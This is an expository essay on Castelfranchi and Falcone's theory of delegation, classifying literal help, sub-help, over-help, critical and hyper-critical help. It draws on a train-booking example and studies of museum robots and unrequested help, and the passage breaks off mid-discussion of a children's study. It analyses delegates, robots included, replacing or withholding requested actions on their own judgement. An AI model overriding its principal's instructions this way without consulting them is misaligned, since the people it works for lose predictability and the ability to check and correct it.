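# Literal Help, Over-Help and Critical Help: How Far a Delegate May Depart from Instructions

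## Delegated tasks and adopted goals

Delegation means relying on another agent to carry out part of one's own plan. A manager delegates to an assistant, a homeowner to a plumber, a computer user to a program. The delegate may do exactly what the delegator asked, do only part of it, do more, or do something different because it thinks that will serve the delegator better. In the 1990s Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, two researchers at Italy's National Research Council in Rome, named and ordered these kinds of help. They wrote for designers of software agents (programs that act for a user without step-by-step direction), but their definitions apply just as well to people. They call the delegator the "client" and the delegate the "contractor".

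The earliest paper is Castelfranchi and Falcone's *"On behalf of .." Theory of delegation and levels of help* (1996), four pages from a September 1995 conference in Naples. They followed it with *Levels of help, levels of delegation and agent modeling* (1996), presented at a workshop in Portland, Oregon, and a journal article, *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998). They then wrote about adjustable autonomy, which means changing during the work how much an agent decides for itself. The first paper on this was a 1999 symposium paper, followed by Falcone's *Levels of delegation and levels of adoption* (2000) and a journal article, Falcone and Castelfranchi's *The human in the loop of a delegated agent* (2001).

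Most systems of cooperating programs at the time used a simple model in which one agent makes a request and another responds with a commitment. Researchers also often defined an agent as something that performs a task "on behalf of" somebody. Castelfranchi and Falcone thought that neither this definition nor talk of an agent's autonomy would have a foundation until someone explained what acting on another's behalf consists of.

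### The task and the plan around it

Suppose Anna asks Ben to book her on the 9:00 train so that she reaches Milan by noon for a meeting. Booking the train is an action, *a*. Being in Milan by noon is the result, *g*, that Anna wants from it. Attending the meeting is the higher goal, *G*, that the result serves.

Anna delegates to Ben the pair (*a*, *g*), which the theory calls a task. In their 1999 symposium paper, *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi give a reason for keeping the two together. Delegating an action always includes delegating some result of it, since the result is the point of having the action done. Anyone who delegates a result also delegates at least one action that produces it, even without knowing which. If Anna had said only "get me to Milan by noon", the task would still include an *a*, which Ben would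 have to find.

The higher goal lies outside the pair, in the delegator's wider plan. It matters because means take their value from their ends, a principle Castelfranchi (2011) states in the lecture slides *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*. If the meeting moves to Tuesday, being in Milan at noon on Monday is probably worth nothing to Anna, although she asked for it and Ben may have arranged it perfectly. It could still be worth something to her, because people often have more than one reason for what they do. Castelfranchi distinguishes the goal that prompts someone to look for a course of action from additional goals without which they would not have chosen that course. For example, Anna may have agreed to travel for the meeting only because she could also see her sister in Milan. If Ben knows only about the meeting, he knows only part of why she wants to be there.

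(The definitions do not settle exactly where *g* stops and *G* begins. The immediate result of a booking is a ticket, and one could treat arrival by noon as a higher goal already. In the train example *g* is arrival by noon throughout. With the line drawn elsewhere, some of Ben's possible responses would fall under a different heading.)

Anna can delegate one part of the plan to Ben without telling him the rest, and Ben can work out the details of his part without reporting them to her. They then carry out a plan that neither knows in full, although at least one of them knows each part. Falcone and Castelfranchi regard this as normal in plans with several agents and as a source of the plans' flexibility.

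### Delegation and adoption as states of mind

Falcone and Castelfranchi start their definition of delegation from the delegator's mental state, and the most basic form, which they call weak delegation, involves no request. For example, Anna might hear that Ben is about to book seats on the 9:00 for the whole office and count on having one. In their analysis, Anna wants the task done, believes that Ben is able to do it and will do it in time, and prefers to have it done through him. Because Ben has a mind, believing that he will do it includes believing that he intends to. Together these conditions make up her trust in Ben, or the potential for relying on him. When she decides to rely on him, she adds two goals: that the booking be made through Ben, and that she not make it herself. She holds the second goal only as long as she holds the first.

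These conditions can all hold without Ben knowing about them. They can hold even for a delegate with no mind, because they describe only the delegator's beliefs and goals.

Adoption is the matching attitude on the delegate's side. Ben adopts Anna's goal when he has it because it is hers, and for as long as it is hers. Castelfranchi writes the definition as a formula, which in slightly tidied notation reads:

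Goal-adopt(*x*, *y*, *p*) = R-Goal(*x*, *p*, Bel(*x*, Goal(*y*, *p*)))

In words, *x* adopts the goal *p* from *y* when *x* has *p* as a goal relative to the belief that *y* has it. The "R" stands for this relativity. If *x* loses the belief, *x* also loses the goal, so Ben has no reason left to book anything once Anna calls to say the trip is off. The formula also makes clear, as the informal version does not, that Ben's goal depends on his *belief* about what Anna wants. If she drops the trip and forgets to tell him, he will go on booking in good faith, and if he has misread her from the start, he will adopt a goal that she never had. Adoption therefore requires the helper to infer what the other person wants, and mistakes in that inference carry over to the adopted goal.

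Castelfranchi distinguishes three motives for adopting another's goal. Adoption is occasionally altruistic, an end in itself. Much more often it is instrumental, as in Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher and the baker. It can also be cooperative, when both parties depend on each other for the same goal. Ben might book the train because he likes Anna, because she pays him, or because he is presenting at the same meeting and needs her there. In each case he has adopted her goal of getting to Milan. This matters because Castelfranchi and Falcone want to study what a delegate does *for* the delegator, and they leave out cases in which it pursues private ends at the delegator's expense. They call the remaining clashes collaborative conflicts, in which the delegate is trying to help better than the delegator asked.

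### What an agreement adds

So far, Anna's reliance and Ben's adoption could each exist without the other. Once Anna asks and Ben accepts, Ben knows that Anna is relying on him, and Anna knows that he has taken on the task. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this a contract, or strict delegation, and they hold that strict delegation and strict adoption are two sides of a single relation.

They spell the contract out as a list of mutual beliefs, which both parties hold and each takes the other to hold. Most of the list repeats Anna's side of weak delegation, which both parties now know about. The new items are that Ben believes he can do the task and that Anna wants it done, that he intends to do it, and that he has a social commitment to Anna to do it for her. The commitment changes the situation most, because after the agreement Ben owes Anna the task. While she was merely counting on the office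 booking, he could have changed his mind without wronging her.

Every item on the list concerns the task (*a*, *g*), and none requires Ben to know about the meeting. Anna and Ben can have a complete contract, with all the mutual beliefs in place, even if Ben doesn't know why she wants to be in Milan. The agreement specifies what he owes her, but it doesn't ensure that he can tell whether doing it will help her.

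In *Delegation as a communicative act*, Dominique Longin and Manh-Hung Nguyen argue that delegation is by nature an act of communication, and that Castelfranchi and Falcone's account leaves this implicit. In their view, when Anna silently counts on Ben, she is only relying on him, which is one part of delegation. To delegate, she must also intend to let Ben know that she is relying on him and that he now has permission to act, and she must have the authority to give that permission. For example, a mechanic may not touch a car until its owner tells him he can. In a stronger form of delegation, such as when a company president sends an employee to a press meeting, the act creates an obligation that the employee cannot refuse.

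This disagreement is partly about words, since "weak delegation" and "reliance" mean much the same thing, but the point about permission is more substantial. In Longin and Nguyen's formal definition, the delegator grants permission for a particular action. If Anna has authorised Ben to charge her card for the 9:00, it is unclear whether she has authorised any other charge. Castelfranchi and Falcone's notion of entitlement covers initiatives that both parties know the delegator will not oppose, but it is not among the conditions of the contract.

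Recent work on AI agents includes such matters in the definition of delegation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines it as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. It also calls for clear roles and boundaries, mechanisms that establish trust, and "clarity of intent". This last condition comes close to requiring the delegator to disclose *G* along with (*a*, *g*).

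### Why a delegate needs initiative

A delegator can specify the exact action ("book the 9:00") or only the result ("get me to Milan by noon"), and most real requests fall somewhere in between. The choice matters because a delegate can depart from an instruction only on the points it specifies.

Falcone and Castelfranchi (2000), in *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor*, argue that a careful delegator need not always specify everything and that a good delegate need not always do as it is told, because the delegator may lack relevant knowledge. Some delegation is only a matter of convenience, as when Anna could book the train herself but would rather not. But people also delegate because they lack the expertise, cannot react fast enough, or do not have up-to-date knowledge of conditions on the spot. Such a delegator cannot write a full specification, because the missing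 information will turn up only where the delegate is working. For the same reason, whatever the delegator does specify may be wrong.

Falcone and Castelfranchi list several ways a request can fall short, and Ben could run into any of them when he opens the booking page. The request may be useful but impossible to carry out, because the 9:00 is full. It may be useless or self-defeating, because engineering works have slowed the line and the 9:00 now arrives at 12:40. It may endanger something else the delegator cares about, such as Anna's 8:30 clinic appointment, which she has forgotten but Ben can see in her calendar. Or the request may be sound but there is a better option, such as an express that leaves a little later and still arrives before eleven.

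In 2023, Cantucci and Falcone's *A Cognitive Approach to Model Intelligent Collaboration in Human-Robot Interaction* restated the argument in terms of robots, using the example of a museum guide. A visitor wearing physiological sensors asks the robot to lead the way to a room with a famous Picasso, and the sensors detect a dangerously abnormal heart rate. The visitor has an interest in staying alive but has not weighed it against seeing the painting, because only the robot has the reading. A robot that only follows the request will lead the sick visitor into a crowded room.

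A delegate can take the initiative by deciding for itself when to act, as Ben does if Anna tells him to buy the ticket once the price looks right, or by offering or providing help that nobody asked for. Falcone and Castelfranchi want both from what they call a real collaborator, as opposed to a tool. The second is much more demanding, because the delegate has to recognise the delegator's goals, plans and interests, reason about them, and come up with alternatives.

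The argument is strong as far as it goes, but Ben, who can see the timetable, may not know the rest of Anna's plan. Perhaps she chose the 9:00 because a colleague is boarding it two stops down the line and they mean to prepare together. His improvement on her instruction is unreliable for the same reason the instruction is, since each of them knows only part of the situation. The case for initiative gives us no way to determine which of them is more likely to be wrong on a given morning.

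Castelfranchi and Falcone write that the more intelligent and autonomous the delegate, the less quickly and passively "obedient" it is, and the more likely its solution is to differ from the one the delegator expected. Their claim rests on reasoning rather than experiment, since an agent that can generate options and choose among them has more ways to depart from the literal instruction. Such an agent does not necessarily serve the delegator worse. Ben may be very dependable in getting Anna to her meeting even if she can't predict which train he will book. But she can no longer know in advance what he will do, which is a real loss if other parts of her plan depend on it.

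It also changes what she has to check. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat checking as a separate action, which the delegator can keep, pass to the delegate or a third party, or drop. If Ben only carries out instructions, Anna can just check whether the ticket says 9:00. Once he is free to choose, a 9:35 ticket could be a mistake or a favour, and to tell which, she needs to know what he knew when he bought it.

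## Literal help, sub-help and over-help

If Anna asks Ben for a 9:00 ticket and he buys one for 9:35, he has replaced part of her plan with his own. Falcone and Castelfranchi call this critical help. He can also leave her plan as it is and take on exactly the part she gave him, or take on less or more than that.

Suppose the journey to Milan requires a change at Bologna. If Ben books the 9:00 and the connection, he gives literal help, because he adopts exactly the task (*a*, *g*) that Anna delegated. If he books only the leg to Bologna, he gives sub-help, which Cantucci and Falcone (2022), in *Autonomous Critical Help by a Robotic Assistant*, define as satisfying only part of the result the delegator asked for. If he books the whole journey plus a taxi from Milan station to the meeting, he gives over-help, because he does (*a*, *g*) and then takes a further step towards *G*.

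One can also write these definitions as relations between sets. Let *D* stand for everything Anna delegated and *A* for everything Ben adopts:

- Literal help: *A* = *D*.
- Sub-help: *A* is a proper part of *D*.
- Over-help: *D* is a proper part of *A*, and the extras fit into Anna's plan without displacing anything in it.

Whether Ben's taxi booking is over-help or critical over-help depends on Anna's plan, which he may never have heard about. If she had not thought about how to get from the station to the meeting, the taxi fits into her plan, and booking it is over-help. If she meant to take the metro, the taxi replaces a step, and booking it is closer to critical over-help, in which the delegate adds to the task and also changes the plan.

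A delegate who adopts the whole task but completes only part of it is also hard to classify. Suppose Ben sets out to book Anna's entire journey and the website crashes after the first leg. Anna has no seat from Bologna whether we call this sub-help or failed literal help, but the distinction matters a great deal when she decides whether to ask Ben again. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe sub-help and over-help as mismatches between what the delegator intends to delegate and what the delegate intends to adopt, which suggests that Ben's booking is failed literal help rather than sub-help.

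The value of sub-help depends on the rest of the task. If Anna asks Ben to phone ten people about the meeting and he phones seven, she has most of what she wanted. A ticket to Bologna is useful if she can still buy the connection, and probably useless if it has sold out. It also matters whether Ben tells her. If he says on Friday that he has only got her as far as Bologna, she has the weekend to book the rest. If he says nothing, nobody is working on the second leg, because relying on Ben partly meant giving up the goal of booking the trip herself.

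### What counts as literal

Anna tells Ben, "Book me on the 9:00 to Milan." Ben knows that her meeting is on Monday and that she always travels second class, so the ordinary meaning of her request is a second-class seat on Monday's 9:00. A 9:00 on any other day, even one next March, would satisfy only her literal words, and so would a first-class ticket at four times the usual price.

Her intention may be different again. Perhaps she is thinking of the fast train, which leaves at 9:10, and has misremembered the time. The 9:00 is a slower train that also gets in before noon. In that case she meant the 9:10, though anyone would have understood her to mean Monday's 9:00. Whether Ben did exactly what she asked depends on which of these we compare his booking with.

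The definitions in the previous section point in two directions here. Delegation starts from the delegator's own goals, so what Anna delegated would seem to be what she had in mind. But a contract consists of mutual beliefs, and Ben can hardly be committed to a train that only Anna was thinking of. Her bare words have no special standing on either account. The ordinary meaning seems the fairer standard for judging Ben, because it was available to him, while her intention is the standard for judging whether she got what she wanted. (If Ben knows about her mistake, the two standards come together again, because he can no longer take her to mean the slow train.)

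The ordinary meaning of a request also includes unstated conditions. In an example from Cantucci and Falcone, an overheated museum visitor asks a robot for fresh air, and the robot has a plan for opening a window. It has to be able to reach and move the window, and it should check whether the museum forbids opening windows and whether doing so would disturb other visitors. If the sill is very low, an open window could endanger a small child. The visitor mentioned none of this, but it would be unreasonable to read the request as asking for air at the risk of a child's life. In Cantucci and Falcone's scheme, a robot can take such social and ethical constraints into account and still adopt the task literally, so even literal help can require a lot of thought.

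### Malicious compliance

Malicious compliance means following the words of an instruction while knowing that this will defeat its purpose. Suppose Ben reads the notice about the engineering works and sees that the 9:00 will arrive too late. He books it anyway and keeps quiet, because he is tired of Anna overruling him. If he had missed the notice, he would have bought the same ticket in good faith, so Anna could not tell from the confirmation email whether he had known about the delay.

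In the innocent case, Ben adopts both parts of the task, *a* and *g*, since he books the train to get Anna to Milan by noon. In the malicious case, he does *a* while believing that *g* will not follow. He knows Anna wants to be there by noon but does not share that goal, so he has not adopted (*a*, *g*). By the definition, then, he isn't giving literal help, even though he did exactly what she said.

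This argument works only if *g* is arrival by noon. If Anna had said only "get me a ticket for the 9:00", *g* could reasonably be just the ticket. Ben would then deliver both *a* and *g* and defeat only *G*, and this would count as literal help under the definition. The classification compares what the delegate does with the task, which is a weakness because someone can satisfy the task completely while working against the plan it belongs to. Falcone and Castelfranchi exclude such cases by restricting the theory to delegates who are trying to help, but a delegator still cannot infer good faith from getting exactly what she asked for.

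There are also cases between innocence and malice. Ben may know about the engineering works and not care, because he sees his job as booking whatever people ask for. Cantucci and Falcone describe a similar case, in which a robot plans a museum tour for a visitor who wants to see a newly decorated stone room. A robot giving literal help puts the room at the end of the tour. Based on the occupancy data, there will probably be a long queue by then, and the museum may close before the visitor gets in. A robot that has these data and still puts the room last isn't malicious, but the visitor may miss the room.

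Telling the delegator usually removes the suspicion of malice. If Ben mentions the engineering works and Anna says to book the 9:00 anyway, he gives ordinary literal help by booking it. She may know that the meeting will start late, and in any case she is no longer relying on a false belief.

### Necessary steps that nobody mentioned

Anna did not ask Ben to log in to the railway's website, type her name or pay, but nobody would call doing these over-help. Cantucci and Falcone's description of a plan helps to explain why. They write a plan as a tuple ⟨*p*, *γ*, *λ*, *b*⟩, where *p* is the result, *γ* the preconditions, *λ* the constraints, and *b* the body, which is the actions or sub-goals that make up the plan. In their example, travelling consists of leaving, moving and arriving, so anyone who delegates a journey delegates all three. Logging in and paying are likewise part of the body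 of booking a train.

Some necessary steps are clearly not part of the delegate's task. To reach Milan by noon, Anna has to get from her flat to the station. Ben's failure to arrange this would not count as sub-help, because Anna has obviously kept that step for herself.

A harder case is a step that neither of them has taken on. Suppose the connection from Bologna requires a separate seat reservation, which Anna doesn't know and Ben discovers while booking. If she delegated the result ("get me to Milan by noon"), the reservation is part of the task, and leaving it out would be sub-help. If she specified only the action, the reservation looks more like an extra, though an odd one, because it adds nothing to the result she asked for and she can't get that result without it.

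This suggests that over-help is help that achieves something beyond *g*, as the taxi does. A step needed to achieve *g* would then not be over-help, even if no one mentioned it.

It doesn't follow that Ben may take every such step. Suppose Anna's card has reached its limit and Ben can pay only by moving money out of her savings account. The transfer is necessary and achieves nothing beyond what she asked for, but most people would want to be consulted first. Longin and Nguyen's point about permission applies here. In the tuple, money on the card is a precondition. Anna presumably assumed it already held and did not expect Ben to make it true. The transfer is therefore a means to the task that she may not have authorised, which is a different problem from doing too much.

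### What over-help requires the delegate to know

To help literally, Ben needs to know only the task and enough context to read the request correctly. Gureckis (2021), in *Deciding how to help*, gives the example of someone picking up a heavy object who asks a friend, "Can you help me lift this?" The friend knows exactly what to do. Gureckis notes that in many other situations, a helper has to make several complex inferences about the other person before helping.

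Useful sub-help takes a little more knowledge, because Ben has to judge which parts of the task are worth having on their own. Over-help takes much more. To book a sensible taxi, Ben needs to know that there is a meeting, where it is, when it starts, that Anna has no other way of getting there, and that she would rather pay than walk. Cantucci and Falcone write that over-help can serve the user's "active goals", meaning goals that the user could reasonably have decided to pursue and that the robot can foresee from its model of the user. The delegate can be wrong about any item in such a model.

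Their museum guide, which runs on the small humanoid robot Nao, illustrates the difference. The robot builds a profile of each visitor that records their favourite artistic period, the periods that don't interest them, and the level of detail they want. A tour that suits the visitor's declared interests counts as literal help. But the robot could not learn from these answers whether the visitor has a lunch reservation or would be pleased if it booked one.

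### When the extra is unwelcome

Ben's taxi may be just what Anna needs if it is pouring and there is a long queue outside the station, but it is redundant if the host of the meeting has already sent a car. Falcone and Castelfranchi list redundancy among the ways in which one agent's initiative can waste time and resources when nobody has reconsidered the general plan. They also warn of interference, which can be fatal to the plan. For example, the host's driver might see Anna's name on a taxi driver's sign, conclude that she has made her own arrangements, and leave with the papers she was meant to read on the way. An extra that interferes like this changes the plan, although Ben believed it would not.

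A taxi that costs sixty euros may be useful to Anna but not worth the money, especially if the fare comes out of a fixed travel allowance that she was saving for the journey home. It is still over-help, because the term describes how Ben's action relates to Anna's request, not whether she is better off.

At least Anna can cancel a taxi. Suppose Ben writes to the host instead, saying that Anna will arrive by half past twelve and would be happy to speak first. She might well have agreed to this, but once the host has rearranged the programme, Ben cannot simply take the message back. The message cost nothing to send, and yet it is the riskier extra. If Ben is wrong about the taxi and Anna notices in time, his mistake costs her a minute or two. If he is wrong about the message, she either gives a talk she hasn't finished preparing or has to explain to the host why she won't. (Whether she has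 grounds to object even to a harmless extra depends on what the two of them understand about Ben's right to take the initiative, which is a question of entitlement.)

### Help without a task

Falcone and Castelfranchi use the phrase "pro-active help" both for going beyond a request and for helping without one. Only the first is over-help. If Ben overhears that Anna has a meeting in Milan and books her a taxi, he is not over-helping, because she has delegated no (*a*, *g*) for him to exceed.

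An extra that has nothing to do with the assigned task is also unrequested help. If Ben books the 9:00 train and then sorts Anna's inbox, he has given literal help with the train and unrequested help with the inbox. The taxi is different because it serves the same higher goal as the ticket.

Philosophers disagree about whether unrequested assistance is help at all. Bottazzi and Troquard's *On Help and Interpersonal Control* summarises Raimo Tuomela's view that one person helps another by contributing to the other's goal, and that the other has to accept the contribution. Bottazzi and Troquard drop the acceptance requirement. They argue that we can help people who are unaware of our help or unwilling to receive it, and that we are prompted to help when someone appears to be trying to do something. Over-help is an awkward case for Tuomela, because Anna accepted Ben's help in general but may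 never have accepted the taxi. On his account, Ben has helped her with the train, but the taxi becomes help only if she accepts it.

Some evidence suggests that people care whether they asked for the help they receive. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) had 761 full-time workers in the United States imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Each read that help came from either a colleague or ChatGPT, and that they either had or had not asked for it. Unrequested help produced more "self-threat", a challenge to people's sense of themselves as competent and independent. Participants who felt more self-threat were less willing to accept the help and expected the technology to be less useful. Even when participants had asked for help, they found it more threatening from ChatGPT than from a colleague.

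In a second experiment, with 571 participants, Harari and Amir divided unrequested AI help into help that the system offered and help that it provided automatically. Both were more threatening than requested help, and there was no significant difference between them, even though a user can decline an offer.

These are reactions to imagined situations. Neither experiment had a condition in which people asked for one thing and received more, so the results apply directly to unrequested help and only by analogy to over-help. Extra help might bother people who asked for help less, because they have already admitted to needing some, or more, if it covers the part of the work they had kept for themselves.

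Maryland Smith Research (2021), describing a study by Marr, Harari and Parke, reports that people who help a colleague on request seem more likeable and competent, but those who help unasked do not always get the same benefit.

### How surplus help can cost its recipient credit

The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and David Silvera observed in *Overhelping* (1996), as Mullen recounts in *From Overhelping to Underhelping*, that the more someone intervenes to help another person succeed, the more observers attribute the success to the helper. Their experiments concerned people who use this effect to damage a performer's reputation, helping so that the performer gets less credit for doing well. The performer may also credit the helper with the success and lose confidence.

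Help can have this effect even when it doesn't work. Gilbert and Silvera call useless aid "especially insidious" because it can make the performer look less competent while the helper appears entirely benevolent. Suppose Anna knows her material and would give a good presentation on her own, but Ben sits beside her and keeps passing her notes she doesn't need. Her chances of doing well are the same, but the audience now has a second explanation for her success.

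The term is nearly the same as Castelfranchi and Falcone's, but Gilbert and Silvera's overhelping exceeds what the performer *needed*, whereas over-help in the theory of delegation exceeds what the delegator *asked for*. Ben could overhelp Anna in the psychologists' sense by giving her exactly the notes she requested, if she could have managed without them. The taxi is over-help in the theory of delegation, but it is unlikely to make anyone think less of her presentation.

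Gilbert and Silvera's overhelper also has a hostile motive, but the observers' inference does not depend on it. The audience sees Ben passing notes whether he wants to undermine Anna or is anxious on her behalf, so a well-meaning delegate can do the same damage by accident. Gilbert and Silvera warn against concluding that helpers are generally ill-intentioned. They claim only that help can harm, and that people know this and can use help to harm when they want to.

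Underhelping, in contrast to overhelping, means giving someone too little assistance, so that they perform badly. Some research suggests that people who want to tarnish another person's image to protect their own self-worth tend to choose underhelping. This would be a hostile counterpart of sub-help, and if Anna found herself in Bologna without a connection, she might have trouble telling it from ordinary sub-help.

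Research on children supports the idea that observers think less of people who receive help, though not uniformly. *Here, Let Me Do It for You* cites experiments in which American children as young as four thought people who received help were less smart. It also cites work by Leonard and colleagues in which an adult told four- and five-year-olds that a task was hard and offered to "just do it for you". These children persisted less on a later task, although nobody was trying to undermine them.

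*Hidden costs of overparenting*, a study of children aged six to eight by Wang, Shachnai and Leonard, complicates this. They proposed that children of this age credit a peer's success to the peer's ability even when a parent has intervened, and they report that children felt worse about their own abilities when adults took over for their peers. That reaction would be strange if the children had given the adult all the credit. Observers may discount a success only when they think the help caused it, and young children think so in some situations but not in others. If so, Anna is more likely to lose credit because of an extra that everyone can see, such as the notes Ben passes during the presentation, than because of one that nobody at the meeting knows about.

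## Critical help and hyper-critical help

Literal help and over-help both leave Anna's chosen action in place. Suppose a strike has cancelled the 9:00 and Ben sees the notice before she does. He books her on the 8:30, which also reaches Milan before noon. This is critical help, which Falcone and Castelfranchi define as achieving the relevant results of the requested action or plan while modifying that action or plan. Ben has replaced the action *a* in the task (*a*, *g*) but kept the goal *g*.

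"Critical" here means that the helper examines the request, not that the help is urgent. Cantucci and Falcone write that their museum robot invites a request from the visitor and then analyses it critically, and Ben does much the same when he checks whether the 9:00 is running. He would also be giving critical help if there were no strike and he had found a faster train. The definition covers both cases, but they differ for Anna. She loses nothing she could have had in the strike, whereas Ben turns down an option that was open to her when he picks the faster train.

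A delegate can also change the action and do more or less than the delegator asked. If Ben books the 8:30 and a taxi from Milan station to the meeting, he gives critical over-help. If the connection from Bologna has sold out and he books the 8:30 only that far, he gives critical sub-help. Let *a′* stand for the action Ben takes and *g′* for what it achieves, counting only the results that matter to Anna's plan:

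- Critical help: *a′* ≠ *a*, and *g′* = *g*.
- Critical over-help: *a′* ≠ *a*, and *g* is a proper part of *g′*.
- Critical sub-help: *a′* ≠ *a*, and *g′* is a proper part of *g*, but not empty.

Falcone and Castelfranchi define hyper-critical help as help in which the delegate adopts goals or interests that the delegator did not take into account, and in doing so neither performs the requested action nor totally achieves the requested results. Suppose that this time the trains are running, but Anna's doctor told her last week not to travel, and in the rush before the meeting she has not connected this with the trip. Ben therefore books nothing.

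| Kind of help | Is the action *a* kept? | Is the result *g* achieved? | Whose judgement of the delegator's interests does the delegate use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Yes | Yes | The delegator's |
| Sub-help | As far as it goes | In part | The delegator's |
| Over-help | Yes | Yes, and more | The delegator's for the task, the delegate's for the extra |
| Critical help | No | Yes | The delegator's for the result, the delegate's for the means |
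| Critical over-help | No | Yes, and more | The delegator's for the result, the delegate's for the means and the extra |
| Critical sub-help | No | In part | The delegator's for the result, the delegate's for the means |
| Hyper-critical help | No | No, or not fully | The delegate's |

The last column follows from what Falcone and Castelfranchi say, although they do not define the kinds of help by whose judgement the delegate uses. When Ben books the 8:30, he accepts Anna's view that being in Milan by noon is worthwhile and decides only how to get her there. When he books nothing because of the doctor, he decides that being there by noon is not worth the consequences.

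Under the definition of critical help, whether an action qualifies depends on which of its many results are "relevant". Suppose the 9:00 is running, but Ben chooses the 8:30 because it is faster, not knowing that Anna meant to prepare with a colleague on the 9:00. He thinks he has kept everything that matters. To Anna, he has kept only part of it, so what he meant as critical help is, for her, critical sub-help.

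Sometimes the result a delegator wants is the action itself. Falcone and Castelfranchi count the execution of an action among the results that a delegator may want to verify. If Anna asks Ben to visit her mother in hospital and he sends flowers instead, he hasn't achieved the result she wanted. Critical help is impossible with such a task, because changing the action also removes the result.

### How the published lists differ

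In their 1999 paper, Falcone and Castelfranchi defined five kinds of help: literal help, over-help, critical help, critical over-help and hyper-critical help. They mentioned sub-help only in passing. A year later, when they examined mismatches between what a client delegates and what a contractor provides, they listed sub-help, over-help, critical help and hyper-critical help. In 2022, Cantucci and Falcone listed six kinds, adding sub-help and critical sub-help to the 1999 list and leaving out hyper-critical help. *Redefining User Expectations* (2023), a study of museum visitors and a robot guide, includes all seven.

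The six kinds of help in the 2022 paper form a complete grid. The delegate either keeps the action or changes it, and achieves less than the requested result, exactly that result, or more. Hyper-critical help doesn't fit in this grid because its definition also includes the interest that the delegate is serving, which may be why it was dropped. But Cantucci and Falcone keep the idea behind it, describing critical help as taking into account needs that the user "cannot or has not been able to assess". In the 1999 scheme, attention to such needs distinguishes *hyper*-critical help, so "critical help" covers more in the 2022 paper than it did originally.

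A small difference in wording also affects how some cases are classified. Under the 1999 definition, the delegate does not "totally" achieve the results, so the delegate may achieve some of them. In *Redefining User Expectations*, the delegate does not satisfy them. Suppose the doctor has allowed Anna short journeys outside the rush hour, and Ben puts her on a later train as far as Bologna. He has changed the action and achieved part of the result for the sake of an interest she had not weighed. This is hyper-critical help under the 1999 wording, but under the later wording it looks like critical sub-help, just as if he had stopped at Bologna because the connection had sold out. The older wording seems better because it separates the two cases by Ben's reason for stopping there, which is what Anna would most want to know.

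### When the delegator asks only for a result

If Anna had said only "get me to Milan by noon", booking the 8:30 would be literal help. So would booking a coach or a hired car, because she left the choice of action to Ben and any reasonable way to achieve *g* would fall within the task. Critical help therefore requires that the delegator specified an action, and the same booking can be literal or critical help depending on Anna's wording. Hyper-critical help depends less on the wording, since a delegate who books nothing fails to achieve *g* however loosely Anna described the means.

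One cannot always tell whether a delegator has specified an action. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that delegating to an autonomous agent always leaves something open, because the agent must at least monitor and adapt its own actions. They add that the delegator and the agent may read the same request at different levels of detail. Anna may say "the 9:00" because she needs that train, or because it was the first one she saw on the timetable. In the second case she mentioned an action without requiring it, and the 8:30 is arguably literal help after all.

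Researchers who test critical help have to decide what the participant delegated, which is difficult. In a pilot study with 26 participants, reported in *Autonomous Critical Help provided by an Artificial Agent*, Cantucci and Falcone had a robot ask each visitor to a virtual museum for a favourite artistic period and then choose a tour. They counted a tour as critical help when it differed from the period the visitor had named. One visitor asked for Cubism and got Neoclassicism. Two asked for Baroque and got Caravaggio, whom art historians usually class as Baroque, so they arguably received what they had asked for. Another visitor asked for sixteenth-century Italian painting in medium detail and got it in high detail. That case is not listed as critical help, although the robot changed something the visitor had specified.

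The Cubism case fits the 1999 definition of critical help only if *g* was a rewarding visit, which the robot may have achieved by other means. If *g* was seeing Cubist art, the robot did not achieve it. One could even call the tour literal help, because Cantucci and Falcone told participants that the robot would pick the most suitable tour for them. On that understanding, participants had delegated the choice itself.

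(When no good match turns up, the robot's procedure ends by picking at random among the periods the visitor has not ruled out. A visitor might enjoy a random tour, but it is hard to see it as an answer to a need she was unable to assess.)

The later study in *Redefining User Expectations* defines the task more exactly, as a tour of artworks from the period the visitor explicitly preferred. In the critical condition, the robot could include important works from other periods, chosen partly by how crowded the simulated rooms were. Because the request was so specific, a visitor who asked for Impressionists and was shown a Renaissance altarpiece would have received a somewhat different result, as well as a different route.

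### When the meeting moves online

Now suppose the trains are running and Anna is well, but the host has moved the meeting online and Ben hears about it first. He books nothing and sets up a video link in her office. He serves *G*, her attending the meeting, but abandons both *a* and *g*.

Most people would call this good help, but none of the definitions fits it. Critical help and critical over-help both require Ben to achieve *g*, and Anna will not be in Milan by noon. It isn't critical sub-help, because she will not get even part of the way. Nor is it hyper-critical help, which requires a goal or interest that she had not taken into account, because attending the meeting was her whole reason for the trip.

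One could try to close the gap by redefining the task so that *g* was "being at the meeting" all along. The video link would then achieve *g* by other means and count as critical help. The theory leaves some freedom about where *g* stops and *G* begins, but choosing the boundary after seeing what Ben did makes the classification nearly worthless, because almost any useful substitution becomes critical help if we describe the result broadly enough.

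Stretching hyper-critical help does not work any better. Anna has failed to take into account that the meeting has moved, but this is a fact about the world, not one of her interests, and Ben serves the interest she had in mind. It seems more sensible to recognise a further kind of help, in which the delegate gives up both the action and the requested result for the sake of the delegator's own higher goal. This would sit between critical and hyper-critical help, since Ben uses his own judgement about what Anna should get from him but accepts her reason for wanting it.

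The definition of adoption also does not quite fit this case, because it ties Ben's goal to Anna's. She still wants to be in Milan by noon, since nobody has told her about the change, so he cannot drop *g* on the grounds that she no longer wants it. He has to reason that she *would* no longer want it if she knew what he knows, which requires knowing why she was going. If he knew about the meeting but not about the sister she hoped to see, he might cancel a trip she still had a reason to make.

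### Three-year-olds and broken cups

Young children will override a request when they can see that it will not serve its purpose. The psychologists Alia Martin and Kristina Olson reported three studies of this in *When kids know better* (2013). The first involved nineteen three-year-olds, according to the BPS Research Digest (2013), the British Psychological Society's research blog. Each child could reach pairs of objects, one working and one not, such as an intact cup and a cup with a hole in the bottom. An experimenter pointed to one object in each pair, asked for it, and said what it was for, such as pouring water.

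When she asked for the working object, the children passed it to her on 97.4% of trials, compared with only 31.6% when she asked for the broken one. When they didn't pass the broken object, they generally gave her the working one instead, and they often explained why without being asked.

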